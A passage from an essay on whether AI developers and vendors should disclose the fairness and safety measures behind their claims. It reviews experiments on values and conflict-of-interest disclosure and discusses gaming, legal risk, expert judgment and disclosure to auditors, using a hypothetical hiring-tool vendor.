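John objected that openness could reduce trust in experts who deserve it. Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Values in environmental research*, tested whether scientists lose credibility when they state their values. They showed 494 Americans a slide by a fictional scientist, Dr. Riley Spence, who concluded either that the plastic additive BPA harms people or that it does not. On some versions, Spence also said that economic growth should be a top national priority, and on others that public health should be.

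People trusted Spence less if he endorsed economic growth (by 0.89 points on a seven-point scale) or public health (by 0.46 points) than if he mentioned neither. In a second experiment, 482 other people saw Spence recommend a policy on BPA. Endorsing growth lowered trust in him by 1.05 points, while endorsing health made no significant difference. Stating a value did not significantly raise trust in any subgroup, even among people who shared it.

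Hicks and Lobato (2022), in *Values disclosures and trust in science*, repeated the first experiment with 988 people. Spence's average trustworthiness rating was only 0.12 points lower when he stated a value, and the confidence interval ran from a loss of 0.28 to a gain of 0.04, so the true effect could be zero or a small loss. When they applied their method of analysis to the 2017 data, they still found a loss of 0.52 points, so the method does not explain the disagreement. They suggest that the COVID-19 pandemic may have gotten people used to scientists who talk about protecting public health.

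In the replication, people's ratings of Spence depended more on what he said than on whether he disclosed a value. They rated him 0.65 points higher when he endorsed health rather than growth, and one point higher when he concluded that BPA was harmful. The sample had more than twice as many liberals as conservatives, so these figures may not hold for the whole country.

These experiments are only loosely relevant to claims about AI. Spence announced a political priority without explaining how it had affected his work, while Alder names a measure and reports what another measure would have shown. Alder's readers also already know that it is a company with a product to sell. Still, the results suggest that readers will respond to the content of an interpretation. An employer who cares about selection rates may trust Alder's tool less after learning that it fails by that measure, and that would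 be sensible.

Research involving AI has so far addressed the question indirectly. In *Value-Based Narratives Foster Trust in Scientists and Communication Behaviors* (2025), American adults read a medical scientist's first-person account of the values that led the scientist to develop AI for diagnosis. Readers who saw the scientist as benevolent identified more with the scientist, and those who identified more were more likely to hold beliefs that matched the story. The study advises scientists to share their altruistic motives. But a company could describe its motives movingly without revealing its fairness threshold, and neither this study nor the BPA experiments tested whether people can use a model card.

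### How disclosure changes the people who disclose

Disclosure can also make the discloser behave worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) studied advisers with a conflict of interest. The details come from Cain's dissertation of the same title. In groups of six to ten, 147 students played a game with six jars of coins, worth $18.16 on average. Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested its value to estimators, who saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away. Estimators always earned more when their estimates were accurate. So did some advisers, but others earned more when the estimates were too high.

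| | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

When the estimators knew about the conflict, advisers inflated their advice by another four dollars. Estimators discounted the advice more, but by less than four dollars, and made larger errors. The differences in earnings between the last two columns narrowly missed statistical significance.

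Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate because they expect estimators to discount what they hear, or because they feel entitled to mislead people who have been warned, which psychologists call moral licensing.

The coin game was flawed because people tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes brought them closer to the truth. The average estimate was most accurate when the conflict was disclosed, although individual estimates varied more. Cain and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which 261 people estimated the prices of four houses worth about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested an average of $236,137, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested $255,394.

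Some later experiments have reproduced the effect, while others have found that disclosure does no harm or improves advice. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that many of the favorable experiments are unrealistic because they make it too obvious that the adviser is lying.

A more useful distinction for AI developers is whether the adviser can avoid the conflict of interest. In Sah and Loewenstein (2014), *Nothing to Declare*, advisers knew how many dots in a large grid were filled, and advisees, who saw only a small corner of it, had to estimate the number. When advisers could not avoid a conflict, disclosure again made their advice more biased. They overstated the number by an average of 92 dots when the conflict was disclosed and 29 when it was not.

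In the next experiment, advisers could choose to be paid for accurate estimates instead of high ones. Without disclosure, 63% chose to be paid for high estimates, which gave them a conflict of interest, compared with 33% when they had to disclose their choice. With disclosure, the share of advisees who gave an accurate estimate rose from 14% to 35%. In a third experiment, 39% of advisers chose the conflict of interest without disclosure, 16% when disclosure was mandatory and 23% when it was voluntary.

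Alder is in both situations. It can't avoid wanting to sell its tool, and telling customers that every vendor prefers flattering measures might make it feel freer to exaggerate. But it does choose its measure, and knowing that it must publish that measure with its reasons gives it a motive to choose one it can defend, much as the advisers gave up a conflict they would have had to admit. This is only an analogy, since none of the advisers had to interpret a contested word.

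A disclosure can also impress people when it should make them cautious. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes an experiment in which about 450 men watched an actor playing a surgeon explain two treatments for prostate cancer. When the surgeon admitted to a bias towards surgery, 74% of the men chose surgery, compared with 65% when he did not. They took the admission as a sign of expertise. Similarly, a customer might see a precise fairness formula and conclude that Alder is good at fairness, when the formula shows only what Alder measured.

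### Gaming and lawsuits

Once people know which measure counts, they may improve the score without improving anything else. Suppose Alder has promised a gap of no more than five points and counts everyone with a rating of 3 or more as qualified. Its tool recommends 39 of 60 qualified men and 32 of 60 qualified women, a gap of about 12 points. Alder could pass by rejecting four of those men at random, which would bring the rates to 58% and 53% without making any woman better off.

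Secrecy would not prevent this, because Alder already knows its own measure. Publishing the measure gives outsiders a chance to notice the trick, especially if Alder also reports how many people of each sex the tool recommended before and after the change. Secrecy helps more with the contents of a test. A developer that knows the questions in a safety benchmark can train its model to answer them, so a tester can keep the scenarios private while publishing the definition of cheating and the scoring rule, as Gray Swan does. A welfare office might also have to hide which answers raise an applicant's risk score, but it could still disclose how it compares wrongful investigations between groups.

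Companies can also try to avoid the duty to disclose. Cain's dissertation warns that people will go to some expense to avoid meeting the technical conditions that trigger a disclosure. New York City's hiring law makes avoidance possible because employers decide privately whether it covers them. A broader trigger would make the duty harder to avoid. If every company that advertises a tool as fair had to name the fairness measure it used, a company could avoid disclosure only by dropping the claim.

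The threat of lawsuits may do more harm, since it can discourage a company from learning about its own system. If Alder calculates selection rates and publishes 40% and 34%, a rejected applicant's lawyer can quote them, a risk Alder can avoid by never calculating them. Searching for better models carries a similar risk. Under US employment law, an employer can lose a case for refusing to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, and the search may produce evidence that one exists.

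This is a serious objection to requiring disclosure of results under rejected alternatives, but a much weaker objection to requiring disclosure of the interpretation itself. If Alder states that it compares qualified applicants, it reveals little that a court could hold against it. Staying silent also has legal risks, as the FTC's case against IntelliVision showed.

Lawmakers could also protect companies that look for problems. US credit law already keeps some voluntary tests confidential if the lender acts to correct any likely violation it finds. That protection excludes analyses of existing loan files, which many fairness tests resemble, so a version for AI would have to be broader. It should still require the company to fix what it finds, or it would protect companies that discover discrimination and do nothing.

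### Reasons that outsiders cannot follow

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen makes a deeper objection in *Transparency Is Surveillance*. Experts often act on reasons that only other experts can appreciate, and some of what they know is a trained sensitivity that they cannot put into words. If they must justify themselves to the public, they can either invent a reason that outsiders will accept, which makes disclosure dishonest, or restrict themselves to decisions that outsiders can follow, which wastes their expertise. Nguyen thinks that transparency does harm even when it works, but he does not conclude that institutions should abandon it, because it also exposes corruption and bias.

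A disclosure requirement might weaken a safety test. Suppose a biologist reviews a model's answers and finds one alarming because of how it combines several harmless-looking steps. She can't state a rule that would pick out such answers. If her company must publish a simple criterion, it may replace her judgment with a multiple-choice score, which is easier to explain but worse at detecting danger.

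Fairness formulas are less vulnerable to this objection. Software needs an explicit formula, so somebody at Alder has already written the measure down. Where the measure is an expert's judgment, the company can disclose that three biologists reviewed each answer, what they were asked to look for, and how often they disagreed. Readers would know what the safety claim is based on, and the biologists would not have to pretend they had followed a rule.

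### Disclosures that nobody reads

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandatory disclosure in general rarely works, because people do not read the documents, do not understand them if they do, and seldom make better decisions as a result. Lawmakers require disclosure for mortgages, medical treatment, online contracts and much else because it seems cheap and offends almost nobody. Each disclosure may look reasonable, but together they demand more attention than anyone has. In the professors' view, shorter and simpler forms do not solve the problem because the decisions themselves are complicated.

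Research on conflicts of interest gives them some support. US law requires drug and device companies to report what they pay doctors, and the reports are published on a website. But Sah cites a study in which only 8% of participants managed to find their own doctor on a similar site run by ProPublica. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) cites another study, in which more than 90% of patients worried little or not at all about researchers' financial ties to drug companies.

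The criticism is strongest against documents for ordinary people who face an unfamiliar choice. A job applicant usually can't choose which screening tool an employer uses, so she has little reason to study its fairness measure. An employer about to buy the tool for thousands of applicants has much more reason to study it, and can pay someone to help. Alder's short sentence beside the word "fair" also takes less effort to read than a mortgage form, though it would lose its effect if every product carried ten such sentences.

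Disclosure can also work when few people read it. Loewenstein and colleagues report that when public disclosure about health and safety has had benefits, it has more often been because the disclosing organizations changed their behavior than because readers made different decisions. The advisers Sah and Loewenstein studied likewise gave up conflicts of interest that they would have had to disclose. One competent critic may be enough to worry a company. But if nobody ever checks, companies will eventually notice and treat disclosure as a formality.

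### Telling auditors instead of the public

A company could avoid some of these drawbacks by giving its full record to an auditor or regulator and only a short statement to everyone else. An auditor can understand error rates, examine private test questions and see the results of rejected alternatives without the company revealing them to a rival or a plaintiff. The EU's technical file works this way, but the public statement may omit the interpretation.

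Experiments give this arrangement some indirect support. In one that Sah describes, advisers stood to gain if the people they advised chose the worse of two lotteries. When the advisers disclosed this themselves, 84% of those people followed the bad advice, compared with 52% when a third party disclosed it, although people trusted the advice about equally in both cases. People apparently found it awkward to refuse an adviser who had just admitted that they stood to gain. Readers of a web page feel little of that pressure, but customers might feel it when a salesperson explains Alder's measure in person.

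A third party can also provide a comparison. Loewenstein and colleagues found that people gave less weight to advice from a conflicted source when they saw unconflicted advice beside it. This worked only under nearly ideal conditions, when people received both pieces of advice at once, knew which source had the conflict, and found the biased advice clearly biased. An auditor could meet the first two conditions by printing its own result, calculated with the measure the vendor rejected, next to the vendor's.

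This arrangement's weakness is that everyone else must rely on the auditor. Alder may choose and pay its own auditor, and a public agency may be no more vigilant, as New York City's enforcement of its hiring law showed. Applicants also have a claim to reasons they can assess, which a confidential file does not satisfy. These are reasons to publish the conception, the measure and the threshold even when an auditor holds the rest. The auditor can then check that the public statement matches the file, which no employer or applicant could do alone.
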